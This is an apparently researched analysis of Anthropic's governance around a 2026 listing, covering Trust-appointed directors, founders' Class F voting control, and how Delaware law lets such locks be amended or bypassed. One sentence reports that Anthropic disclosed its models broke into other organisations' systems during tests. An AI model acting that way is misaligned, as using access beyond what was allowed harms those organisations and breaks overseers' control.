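| Vas Narasimhan | When the board grew to seven seats | April 2026 | Unknown |

Liddell's place in this list is an inference, because Anthropic did not say who appointed him. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the seven-member board, which means at least four. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are three of them. The fourth could have been Daniela Amodei, but loops lists her among the directors elected by ordinary shareholders, which leaves Liddell.

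The trustees got their majority on 14 April 2026, about seventeen months after they first had a right to one and more than a year before 24 May 2027, the latest date the certificate had allowed. The schedule allowed the trustees to fill seats but did not require them to, so they were probably responsible for some of the delay. The company may have contributed too. By the middle of 2025 the board had five members, three of whom the Trust had not chosen, so adding a third Trust director required either an extra seat or a resignation.

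The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still empty on 7 October. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* correctly reported that month that the Trust could appoint a majority of the board, but at the last known count only three of the Trust's four seats were filled. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, gives the board roles of Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan and mentions no fourth director from the Trust.

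Before the listing, the trustees could apparently fill the vacant seat on their own. They now need a board committee's consent to seat or remove that director. If the seat was still empty on 19 November, the delay meant they lost the chance to fill it without that consent.

The delays also meant that the Trust's directors lacked a majority when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development in February 2026. They held three of the six filled seats, and Liddell had joined less than two weeks earlier. They again held three of six in July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The trustees could have had a majority in place both times, though it might have made the same choices, since these directors have the same duties as the others.

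All four directors joined while the Trust had only three members, and Shah is the only trustee who was there for every appointment. He therefore seems to have had more influence over the board than any other trustee, even though his colleagues must re-elect him each year.

### What the trustees do between appointments

Some trustees may contribute to Anthropic's work as well as advise its board and management. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said he would "lend his insight to our economic research". Helping with research could teach him a good deal about the company, but it is different from overseeing the company, and people often find it harder to criticise work they have helped with.

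Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation, and Stubbs is a professor, so these three can presumably give the Trust only part of their time. OpenAI's critics saw the same weakness in its nonprofit's directors. It is unclear whether the trustees have their own staff.

Most of what outsiders know about the trustees' advice comes from Anthropic, and loops points out that the Trust does not have to make public filings about its governing agreement. In a January 2026 farewell announcement on Anthropic's website, departing trustee Bahl praised how seriously the company's leaders approached safety, and Robinson, who was also leaving, said he was impressed by how well their commitment had endured as Anthropic grew. Their praise is more credible than an executive's because neither had a financial stake to protect. But people seldom criticize a company in a farewell announcement on its own website,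 and this one came about a month before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

### Has the Trust lost its expertise in AI safety?

In 2023, Anthropic listed the trustees' fields of expertise as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, in that order. Financial Express reports that the prospectus still includes AI safety. Fontaine clearly covers national security and Bernanke public policy, and Shah's work in global health arguably counts as social enterprise. None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety. The last trustee who had, Christiano, left in April 2024.

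Cuéllar helped lead a California working group on frontier AI. A study he co-led in 2025 informed a state law that protects AI whistleblowers and requires large developers to report incidents. He now works for Anthropic.

Anthropic says it made the newer appointments to broaden the Trust. In January it explained that advanced AI would have major consequences for global health, international security and society. It had similarly linked Fontaine's appointment to the geopolitical risks of more capable AI. Government decisions in 2026 support this argument, because trustees who understand governments can help Anthropic deal with them. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military use, and the Trump administration temporarily banned the company from selling its most advanced models to foreigners.

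However, a company in a dispute with its government would also want such people for commercial reasons. Cuéllar's new job is to manage the company's relationship with the government, which shows how easily the same skills can serve either the Trust or the company.

Mowshowitz writes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", much as Stein-Perlman had feared in 2024. One could reply that the trustees choose directors and do not assess models, so they mainly need to judge people well. They could elect directors who understand AI safety and ask outside experts for help.

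This reply is weaker because the trustees have not elected such a director. The four they chose came from software, entertainment, business and government, and medicine. Narasimhan's experience is probably the most relevant, because a drug company must regularly decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. But none of the four is a specialist who could easily check management's technical judgement about AI risk. On Anthropic's board, that expertise comes mainly from Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the board is supposed to supervise. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is stronger in this respect because it has Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, and now Christiano himself.

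Stubbs's appointment may help a little, because he could probably read a model's safety tests critically even though he has not worked on AI safety. He worked on the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence against the prevailing view in his field. He belongs to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology, and he has written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI.

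Tallarita's worry about the number of AI experts on OpenAI's 2023 board is a reason to include outsiders alongside specialists, but not a reason to have no specialists at all. The critics are therefore probably right that the Trust has become less able to judge AI risk for itself, even if it is better equipped for other decisions. The trustees could correct much of this weakness by giving their empty seat to an AI safety researcher.

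### No public disagreement

The trustees are not known to have removed a director or publicly opposed Anthropic's management. The Trust also does not seem to have commented publicly on the February policy change or the July test incidents. The trustees probably had a chance to object to the policy change in private, but whether they did is not public.

The trustees' silence fits almost every theory of how the Trust works. Fried and Reiter expect trustees to back down before a confrontation, which would usually happen in private. If the trustees are as subordinate to investors as Stein-Perlman believes, they would have little reason to speak up. They may also agree with management, because they consult Anthropic before choosing new trustees and so are unlikely to pick many people who think the company is badly wrong.

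OpenAI's safety committee appears more active than Anthropic's trustees partly because of a lawsuit. Kolter had to testify at Musk's trial, which is how the public learned that the committee had twice asked to delay a model. Anthropic's trustees are not known to have testified under oath, so they may have won similar delays without outsiders hearing about it, or they may never have asked for one.

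The trustees have not thrown the company into chaos in three years, which is slight evidence against the fear that a group of outsiders would suddenly do so. But the directors they chose are known to have held a board majority for only 38 days of that time, so they had little opportunity.

The empty board seats are better evidence than the silence because they do not depend on what anyone said in private. As far as the public documents show, the trustees did not need management's permission to replace Kreps. Finding a good director for a company about to go public can take months, but trustees who expected to need votes against management would probably have moved faster.

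## Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion.

Anthropic calls its structure "novel" in the registration statement it filed on 26 October. It told investors that no public company offered a direct precedent, according to CNBC reporting relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Many founders hold shares with extra votes, and Danish foundations have controlled listed companies for generations. Anthropic combines the two ideas by having trustees choose most of the directors and founders decide nearly everything else that shareholders vote on.

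### Five classes of share

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on the company's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters, including elections of directors outside the Trust's seats | None |
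| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, but has no vote on general matters | None |

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A large sale by Amazon would therefore create new votes without Anthropic issuing any shares. The founders would keep the same majority, and the buyers would share the remaining 49.9% of the votes with the other Class A holders, whose influence would shrink a little.

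The Class E share seems to matter only in unusual situations, probably including an attempt to override the Trust. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees can override the Trust if they act together.

### How seven people cast one vote

Anthropic recalculates the number of votes carried by the founders' Class F share for each shareholder vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. This keeps the share from losing voting power when the company issues stock. If Class A holders have A votes between them, the Class F share gets A × 0.501/0.499, slightly more than A. With 10 billion Class A votes, it would carry about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued another billion Class A shares, it would carry about 11.04 billion.

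The founders can also vote their own Class A shares however they like. Their holdings listed by Financial Express add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) puts the total after the listing at about 13.2 billion, so the founders own roughly an eighth of the company. If all seven voted together, they would have around 56% of the general votes, and probably more, because the total includes non-voting Class N shares.

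The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore direct it, although Libnanews reports that some decisions need a larger majority. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has no more say in the LLC than the other six members. The Straits Times contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk.

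If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A holders, provided enough of them vote. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders favour it by 60% to 40%. The Class F share's 50.1% of the vote then splits in the same proportion, about 30 points for and 20 against, so the final result is also 60 to 40.

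In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer describes this as giving the tie-breaker to the public. That is nearly right, but Class A holders also include employees, early investors and the founders themselves. The rule gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences privately, because an open split would give the decision to the investors the share is supposed to protect them from.

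The 50.1% lets the founders block a merger but not sell the company on their own. Delaware law normally requires the board to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. A board majority could therefore stop a sale even if all seven founders wanted it.

### The seven board seats

| Seat | How the director is chosen | Probable holder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Trust elects and removes | Reed Hastings, lead independent director |
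| 2 | The Trust elects and removes | Vas Narasimhan, safety and risk committee |
| 3 | The Trust elects and removes | Chris Liddell, safety and risk committee |
| 4 | Shareholders elect, with 50.1% of the votes held by Founder LLC | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| 5 | Shareholders elect, as for seat 4 | Daniela Amodei, president and chair |
| 6 | Shareholders elect, as for seat 4 | Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist |
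| 7 | The Trust nominates, and the nominating committee must consent | Empty on 7 October |

The names are inferred from the April list of directors in R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026), leaving out Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. Anthropic might instead have put one of the Trust's three sitting directors in the seventh seat. Even then, the trustees could fill the vacancy without anyone's consent.

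The rule for the seventh seat comes from the Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, which says the founders are expected to control the nominating committee. The cover of the registration statement does not mention the need for the committee's consent, and says that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who will make up a majority of the authorised seats. Both descriptions can be true if the seventh director counts as a Class T director, but someone who read only the cover would think the trustees could decide who holds four seats without anyone else's consent.

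Once in place, the seventh director may have the most secure seat on the board, because the trustees cannot dismiss that director without the committee, and the founders do not seem able to do so without the trustees. This could make the director an independent swing vote, like the third arbitrator in a commercial dispute, whom the two sides sometimes choose together after each has chosen one. But arbitration rules usually let an outside party appoint the third arbitrator if the two sides cannot agree. The Associated Press report mentions no such procedure at Anthropic.

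### If the trustees want a new majority

Suppose the trustees conclude that Anthropic should stop training a model, but the board refuses to order it. The trustees then decide to replace four directors, and the founders object.

The trustees can remove the directors in the first three seats and elect people who share their view. They have no power over the three directors elected by shareholders. To get a majority, they ask the nominating committee to let them remove the seventh director, and it refuses. The new board has three directors who favour stopping, probably three who oppose it, and a seventh whom the trustees could not replace.

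The board can stop the training run only if the seventh director sides with the trustees, because the other six directors are split three to three. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, similarly says in the Associated Press report that trustees who disagree with the directors have to remove them, and "they may not be able to remove a majority".

A vacancy in the seventh seat would leave three votes on each side, and a tied motion fails. The certificate Anthropic adopted in September also let Dario Amodei break ties. If that rule survived the listing, he could pass management's proposals as well as block other people's. An empty seat therefore favours management whenever the trustees want to stop something already under way, and a committee under the founders' control would have little reason to fill it quickly.

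Even with four votes, the trustees' allies would have less power over the chief executive than OpenAI's directors had in 2023. They could dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but he would remain a director because the founders control the shareholder vote for his board seat. He could still attend and vote at board meetings while his successor tried to establish authority. This would make it harder to repeat OpenAI's five-day removal of Sam Altman, whether or not the chief executive deserved to go.

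### If the founders want a director the trustees reject

The founders decide who fills seats four to six. Four of them can direct the Class F share to support a candidate, who then gets 50.1% of the vote even if every Class A holder votes for somebody else. The Class T share does not count in this election, and the trustees cannot remove the winner. Unless an agreement with investors prevents it, the founders could replace Razavi with a third founder.

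The founders cannot elect their own candidate to any of the Trust's first three seats. The Legal 500 newsletter says the Class F share votes on everything put to stockholders, but the registration statement excludes the election of Class T directors. The founders would have to persuade the trustees to accept their candidate.

The founders can fill the seventh seat only with someone the trustees have nominated, but the committee can reject nominees until the trustees offer one it accepts. The trustees must then compromise or leave the seat vacant. They would have more bargaining power if their directors could delay something the founders needed the board to approve, such as a large share issue.

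### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose or recommend candidates for the board. It exempts controlled companies, where one person, group or organisation holds more than half the voting power to elect directors. The Reuters report on KSL says Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee.

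Oddly, the trustees' right to elect most of the directors legally allows a founder to sit on the committee that may refuse one of their choices. The exemption permits this but doesn't require it, so Anthropic could have formed an independent committee. That committee could still have given a second opinion on the seventh director, without including the people whom the director may have to oppose.

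The evidence that the founders control the committee is incomplete. The Reuters report names only one founder on it, and the Amodeis are the only founders known to sit on the board. If the committee has three members, the founders would control it only if both Amodeis were on it, or if one of them had a reliable ally there. A committee with a majority of independent directors might agree to a nominee whom Daniela Amodei opposed.

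### When too few founders remain

The Class F share has no expiry date. It can end if fewer than three founders qualify as members of Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. If the number of qualifying founders fell to two on 1 January 2030 and stayed there, the share would last until about 25 June 2031. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end it, according to Libnanews.

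The threshold of three allows power to become much more concentrated than it is now. Four people can now direct the Class F share, but if only three founders remained, two would normally be enough. If those three included the Amodeis, who are brother and sister, the siblings could together control every general shareholder vote. The 450-day wait might extend this concentration further, because the share presumably keeps its votes until Anthropic takes it back. The wait gives the board and investors time to prepare for a different balance of power, but it is generous to a group that has already shrunk to two people or fewer.

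Once the Class F share no longer exists, Class A holders will decide general matters and elect the directors the Trust does not appoint. The trustees will keep their right to appoint directors as long as the Class T share remains. They would no longer face a single bloc with a guaranteed majority of the general votes, but they still cannot manage the business, so Mowshowitz goes too far in expecting the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

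Anthropic also plans to stagger its board at that point. According to the Reuters report, the directors will be split into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms. On a board of seven, two or three directors would come up for election each year. Staggered boards were once a common defense against hostile takeovers, because a bidder who bought most of the shares could not replace the whole board at one meeting. Most large American companies have since moved to annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders.

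A staggered board adds little protection while the Trust chooses most of the directors, because a bidder could not win a majority of the seats. It would matter much more if the Class T share also no longer existed. Anthropic has considered the related danger that someone with no duty to the mission might acquire the Class T share. The board would still have to follow the terms on the company's public benefit purpose, but the new holder would choose most of its directors.

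Staggering could also weaken the trustees if Anthropic wrote the rules carelessly. By default, Delaware shareholders can remove members of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The certificate can override this, and Anthropic's description of the Trust's power to remove directors suggests that it does. Without the override, trustees who lost confidence in a director might have to wait up to three years to replace that director.

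### Do the founders protect the mission or escape supervision?

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by saying that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since, which is some evidence that they share a purpose and would not sell to the first high bidder. Buyers of Class A shares cannot vote the founders out if they dislike the company's decisions, which Anthropic warns may hurt their financial interests in the short, medium or long term.

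The filing's history supports this argument. The Legal 500 newsletter compares Anthropic's seven drafts and finds no founder share in the first, which left control with the Trust. Under that draft, Class A holders would presumably have elected the remaining directors. That would have given much more influence over those seats to fund managers and other outside investors, who have made no promise to put safety first. The Class F share took that power from investors without taking any seats from the trustees.

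The case against the founders is that they also lead the company, and the Trust's directors are meant to supervise its leaders. Each also holds about $20 billion of stock at $83 a share, even after selling roughly $280 million in the offering. If a long pause cut the share price by a fifth, each would lose about $4 billion on paper. Their promise to give away 80% of their equity reduces the personal loss, but a founder who wants to do good with the money still has a reason to want a high price.

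*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) objects more broadly that a small group's judgements about safety and acceptable use may shape Claude for years, and that neither customers nor public shareholders can replace that group. The founders' record partly supports this worry. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, when founders held its two most senior jobs and it had no public shareholders to press for the change.

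The argument about market pressure supports the Class F share better than it supports the committee's power over the seventh seat. That power restrains the trustees, and it does not protect the mission from public investors because they already had no vote on the Trust's directors. Someone who thinks OpenAI's board acted rashly in 2023 may welcome the restraint, since a few outsiders could otherwise change the majority of a trillion-dollar company's board in a day. But the shareholder override, which requires a large majority, already guarded against reckless trustees. The consent rule lets a small committee prevent the trustees from forming a majority, without giving the public a reason.

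### How investors and advisers have responded

The structure did not stop investors from buying. Anthropic sold its shares for $5 more than the top of its marketed range, and Freedom Bunker cites a Bloomberg report that orders came to about six times the shares on offer. Large investors were therefore willing to accept weak voting rights in exchange for a part of Anthropic's growth, but we can't tell whether they liked the terms, because nobody offered them the same company with ordinary voting rights at a different price.

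Before the sale, some critics feared that founder shares and the Trust's powers would together leave public shareholders with little influence over strategy, according to an October Fortune report relayed in UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. Protos notes that Anthropic itself tells Class A buyers they cannot change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

The Legal 500 newsletter, which appeared after the listing but discusses the October filing as new, takes a more favourable view and advises other founders to do something similar. It says they should write their control into the certificate before selling the first public share, and disclose it on the cover so that investors can adjust the price they pay. Cloudflare's founders tried to add such control seven years after their company listed and ended up in court. The newsletter also expects proxy advisers,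 the firms that recommend to large investors how to vote, to ask first what happens when Anthropic's founders disagree. Their advice could decide a vote only then, because as long as four founders agree, Class A holders can only register a protest or sell their shares.

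## How each lock can be amended, bypassed or dissolved

The founders' 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes is enough to approve most changes to the company's legal structure, because Delaware law normally requires only a simple majority of shareholder votes. But the founders cannot start such a change by voting. An amendment, a merger or a move to another state begins with a board resolution, so whoever controls the board can block it before shareholders vote. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's whole board and can therefore block almost any of these changes. Anthropic's trustees can count on only three of seven seats, so they depend more on the exact wording of the company's documents.

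### Amending the certificate

Section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law sets out the ordinary way to amend a company's charter. The board proposes an amendment, and shareholders with a majority of all the votes that could be cast must approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting against.

A class of shares also gets a separate vote on any amendment that would change its "powers, preferences, or special rights" for the worse. This is the Trust's main default protection. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so the separate vote gives it a veto. If the board and the founders tried to reduce the number of directors the trustees elect, the trustees could block the change.

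Under the reasoning of a January 2024 Delaware Supreme Court decision, the trustees' veto would not automatically cover removing Anthropic's public purpose. Fox and Snap had amended their certificates to protect officers from some lawsuits, and holders of non-voting shares argued that they should have had a class vote because they had lost a right to sue. The court disagreed, because the right belonged to all shareholders and was not special to their class. By that test, Anthropic's public purpose is not a special right of the Class T share.

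A company can fill such gaps by writing a higher voting threshold into its certificate. Section 242 then allows only the same large majority to change that threshold. Without this rule, a 51% majority could delete an 85% requirement and then do whatever the requirement had prevented.

According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the company's 2024 certificate required approval from a large majority of shareholders and at least 75% of the board to change either the terms of the Class T stock or the article on amendments. This requirement apparently did not cover the purpose clause, so unless another term protected it, rewriting the mission was easier than taking power from the trustees who were there to protect it.

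Anthropic amended its certificate again in 2026. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reports that in September the company asked shareholders to approve the founders' voting power, which would last as long as three of the seven kept a minimum number of shares. If an amendment also made the trustees' fourth board seat subject to a committee's consent, Delaware law would ordinarily have required the Trust's vote, so the trustees probably agreed to give up part of their own power. They may have accepted this to keep fund managers from choosing the other directors, but they have not publicly explained why.

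### Dropping public benefit status

When Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, it required two-thirds of the votes to give up the status through an amendment or a merger. The legislature removed that requirement in 2020, so an ordinary majority is now enough unless the certificate sets a higher threshold. The same reform made the status easier to adopt, and companies are probably more willing to adopt a status they can later drop. The software company Veeva, which Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* lists among the few public companies with the status, converted in 2021.

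Public shareholders could not on their own stop Anthropic from dropping its public benefit status, because four founders can direct the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote, so the protection would have to come from the board. But Anthropic's leaders could make the change without any outsider's agreement if the seventh board seat is empty, the chief executive's power to break ties survived the listing, and no higher threshold applies.

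Dropping the status would be harder for OpenAI, because it would delete the company's stated public benefit and so presumably count as a change of mission. Such a change requires the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to California's attorney general.

Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. In August 2025 CNBC reported that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, citing state records obtained by the watchdog group The Midas Project. xAI had not announced the change, so the public learned of it more than a year late. Nevada generally requires two-thirds of the votes to drop the status, but that is a small obstacle at a private company whose founder and close investors hold most of the stock. xAI had nothing like Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Foundation, so its case is evidence only that benefit status is weak on its own.

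### Merging with a new company

In a merger, one company absorbs another, and the merger agreement specifies what each company's shares become. Section 251 of Delaware's corporation law requires approval by the board and a majority of the votes, but it gives no class of shares a separate vote by default. Delaware courts treat the merger and amendment rules as independent, so directors can often use a merger to make a change that a class of shareholders could have blocked as an amendment.

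The leading case is *Elliott v. Avatex* (1998). Avatex's certificate gave its preferred shareholders a two-thirds class vote on changes that would materially harm them. Avatex created a subsidiary called Xetava and planned to merge into it. The merger would have converted the preferred shares into ordinary Xetava shares and eliminated the old certificate, including its protections. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the preferred shareholders were entitled to their vote because the certificate covered changes made "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In a 1989 case, preferred shareholders whose certificate lacked such words had lost.

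The same manoeuvre could in principle remove Anthropic's Trust. Suppose Anthropic's certificate protected the Class T share against amendments but did not mention mergers. Anthropic could create a subsidiary whose certificate was identical but omitted the Class T share, and then merge into it. Four directors would approve the merger, and the founders' share would have enough votes to win shareholder approval. The Trust might receive one ordinary share, worth $83 at the listing price, in exchange for its power over the board.

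The specialists who drafted the Trust probably didn't miss such a well-known trap. A judge might also block a merger whose only purpose was to disenfranchise the trustees, since Delaware courts sometimes stop directors from using a lawful power unfairly. But a lawsuit is a much less certain defence than a few words in the certificate. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit, is less exposed because it can replace the whole board and a sale of the company needs its approval.

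### Moving to another state

Section 266 lets a Delaware corporation become a company governed by another state's law. Until August 2022 every shareholder had to agree, including those whose shares normally had no vote. Now the board and a majority of the votes are enough. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court made such moves easier for directors to defend in court. It applied the lenient business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's move to Nevada, despite shareholders' objection that the move would make its directors harder to sue.

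If a company reincorporated in another state, that state's law would decide what directors must consider and who can sue them, so the move could weaken a lock even if the company's stated purpose did not change. Moving by conversion could also help the company get round a class veto that covers amendments and mergers but not conversions.

To stop a conversion, Anthropic's trustees would need enough votes on the board or a veto in the certificate, as they would to stop a merger. OpenAI's duty to notify California before moving a headquarters out of the state might not cover a conversion, because a company can change its legal home without moving its headquarters. Delaware's attorney general would probably still get notice.

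### Selling or licensing the models

Shareholders vote on a sale of assets only if the company is selling all or substantially all of them. Delaware courts read "substantially all" narrowly. In 2004 a judge let the newspaper company Hollinger International sell the Telegraph group, which made up roughly half of the company's value, without a shareholder vote.

The rule fits AI models badly, because a developer can license a model and still keep it. The board or management can usually approve a licence as ordinary business, and the licensee does not take on the developer's public purpose. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up that was also a public benefit corporation. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection kept its certificate and public purpose, but most of the people who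 could have pursued that purpose now worked for Microsoft.

OpenAI needs the Foundation's approval to sell a material part of its assets, a much lower threshold than "substantially all". A non-exclusive licence might still not need approval, and Microsoft already has one through 2032.

Anthropic must notify its Trust before some transfers. For a transfer of shares with half or more of the votes, the 2024 certificate required five calendar days' notice. That gives the trustees enough time to call a board meeting, but hardly enough to find new directors if the existing ones won't act. California's attorney general gets more than four times as long to review a change of control at OpenAI.

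### Rewriting the purpose

Anthropic has changed its purpose clause once. Willison (2026) compared the company's certificates and found that in 2021 its stated benefit was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 has "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead.

This amendment seems to strengthen the clause. Under the old wording, almost any useful product could count as a technological improvement, whereas the words "long term" give directors a better argument for delaying a profitable model. But the new clause is also vague, and a later board could use the same procedure to weaken it.

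OpenAI's best-known changes to its mission wording are in the nonprofit's tax returns. An early version said OpenAI wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, but OpenAI had dropped this by its 2018 return. Later returns described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 return left out both the mention of safety and the phrase about financial return. Nobody outside OpenAI had to consent to these changes, because a tax return only describes a charity's mission.

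### Changing the people

The people who apply a purpose can change while its wording stays the same. OpenAI's settlement in November 2023 replaced most of the nonprofit's board without amending its mission, so no threshold for amendments could have prevented the change. The new directors had the same legal duty as the old ones but took a different view of Sam Altman.

A lock can be bypassed by changing its guardians, and this is hard to prevent because every lock needs some way to replace people who die, resign or do the job badly. Anthropic's trustees choose their successors. When only three were serving, two could presumably have outvoted the third on a new appointment, so leaving seats empty made the Trust easier to reshape. At OpenAI, six of the Foundation's 11 directors could presumably outvote the other five in the same way. A lock is safer if its guardians' terms end at different times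 and vacancies must be filled by a deadline.

The table summarizes these routes, on the assumption that Anthropic's certificate sets no thresholds above Delaware's defaults except those already described.

| Route | OpenAI: consent needed and who could block | Anthropic: consent needed and who could block | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the certificate | Board and a majority of votes. The Foundation can veto changes that particularly harm its Class N shares. | Board and a majority of votes. The founders can block any change, and the Trust can veto harm to its Class T share. | Anthropic: several times, most recently for its listing. OpenAI: no weakening amendment known since October 2025. |
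| Drop public benefit status | As above, with the Foundation's approval if this counts as a change of mission. | Board and a majority of votes. The founders can block it, as can the Trust's directors if they have enough votes. | Neither. xAI has. |
| Merge | Board, shareholders and the Foundation. | Board and a majority of votes. The founders can block it. A Trust veto depends on the certificate's wording. | Neither. |
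| Move to another state | Board and shareholders. The Foundation can block it through the board. | As for a merger. | Neither, since taking their present form. |
| Sell or license models | Foundation approval for a material sale. Management or the board can grant most licences. | Usually management or the board. The Trust gets notice of some transfers. | OpenAI: licence to Microsoft. Anthropic: no transfer of a capable model known. |
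| Rewrite the purpose | Board, shareholders and the Foundation, after notice to California. | Board and a majority of votes. The founders can block it, but a Trust veto is uncertain. | Anthropic: after 2021. OpenAI: in tax returns. |
| Change the people | The Foundation's directors choose the company's directors and their own successors. | Trustees choose their successors and three directors. Founders can elect three more. | Both. |

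OpenAI's lock also depends on an agreement with California, which the company and the attorney general can change together. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change it after struggling to go public at a reasonable valuation, and added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

### The override of Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's Trust arrangement includes a way out that ordinary Delaware companies do not have. Part of it was in the company's certificate of incorporation, and part is probably in the Trust Agreement.

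Under the 2024 certificate, shareholders could approve a change to the Trust's powers with 75% of the votes until November 2025, and 85% after that, not counting the Trust's own stock or non-voting preferred stock. They could also approve it with a combination of majorities among the founders' stock and the preferred stock that investors hold. The change separately needed 75% of the board, which is six votes on a full board of seven, so any two of the Trust's directors could have blocked it.

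This is stricter than the override Anthropic had described publicly, which needed only a large enough majority of shareholders. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* suggests that Anthropic may have been describing the Trust Agreement. The certificate adopted in September 2026 supports that explanation, since loops found no term in it that lets other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T share required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The power to dismantle the Trust must therefore be elsewhere, presumably in the Trust Agreement.

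An override in the agreement could be more powerful than one in the certificate. If the agreement let 85% of shareholders replace the trustees or change their instructions, the certificate would still require the Trust's consent before the Trust lost its share, but the new trustees could give that consent. The board might have no part in the decision, in which case the Trust's directors could not use their votes to protect the Trust.

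Companies usually have to file important contracts when they go public, but it is unclear whether Anthropic published the Trust Agreement when it listed. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus sets separate amendment conditions for the Class T share and the founders' share. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust, perhaps through the employees' Class E votes.

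If Mowshowitz is right, Fried and Reiter's defence of the override as investor protection applies less well, because the people with that power would include the executives the Trust's directors are meant to supervise.

### Counting the votes

It is unclear whether the 75% and 85% thresholds still apply after the listing, or which shares now count towards them. They still illustrate how much depends on the rules for counting. Suppose there are 10 billion Class A shares. Based on the holdings listed by Financial Express, the seven founders own about 1.7 billion, and everyone else owns the other 8.3 billion.

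| Votes that count | Founders' votes | Extra votes needed for 75% | Extra votes needed for 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A only | 1.7 billion of 10 billion | 5.8 billion (70% of the other holders' votes) | 6.8 billion (82%) |
| Class A and the founders' Class F share | 11.7 billion of 20 billion | 3.3 billion (40%) | 5.3 billion (64%) |

If only Class A shares count, the founders can block an 85% vote by themselves, because all the other holders together have 83%. This depends on how many shares are in non-voting classes. Anthropic has issued about 13.2 billion shares in total. If nearly all of them could vote, the founders' 1.7 billion would fall short of the 15% needed to block, but the founders have a veto if fewer than about 11.3 billion can vote.

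Counting the Class F share makes the founders much stronger. At the 85% threshold, they would need fewer than two-thirds of the other votes to remove the Trust, and investors could not remove it without them. But the founders would still be 5.3 billion votes short. Employees' ordinary shares probably wouldn't cover that, because it equals about 40% of all the shares Anthropic has issued.

So for founders and employees to overrule the Trust together, the threshold must be lower or the Class E shares carry extra weight. The override might instead require separate approvals from the Class F share and a majority of the Class E votes. Four of the seven founders and just over half of the employees' votes would then be enough, and outside investors would have no part in the decision.

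Requiring the employees' support would still restrain the founders. Many people joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, and they might refuse to remove trustees who had objected to a reckless release. The main reason to doubt this is that more than nine in ten OpenAI employees sided with the chief executive against the board in 2023. Employees who own shares would also lose money in a long pause. The founders could probably win an override most easily when the trustees wanted the company to give up the most.

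### Keeping an exit or closing it

The best reason to keep a way to undo a lock is that its designers make mistakes. Trustees who choose their own successors could also come under the influence of a government, a competitor or a small faction, and a Trust that nobody could change would then protect them from removal.

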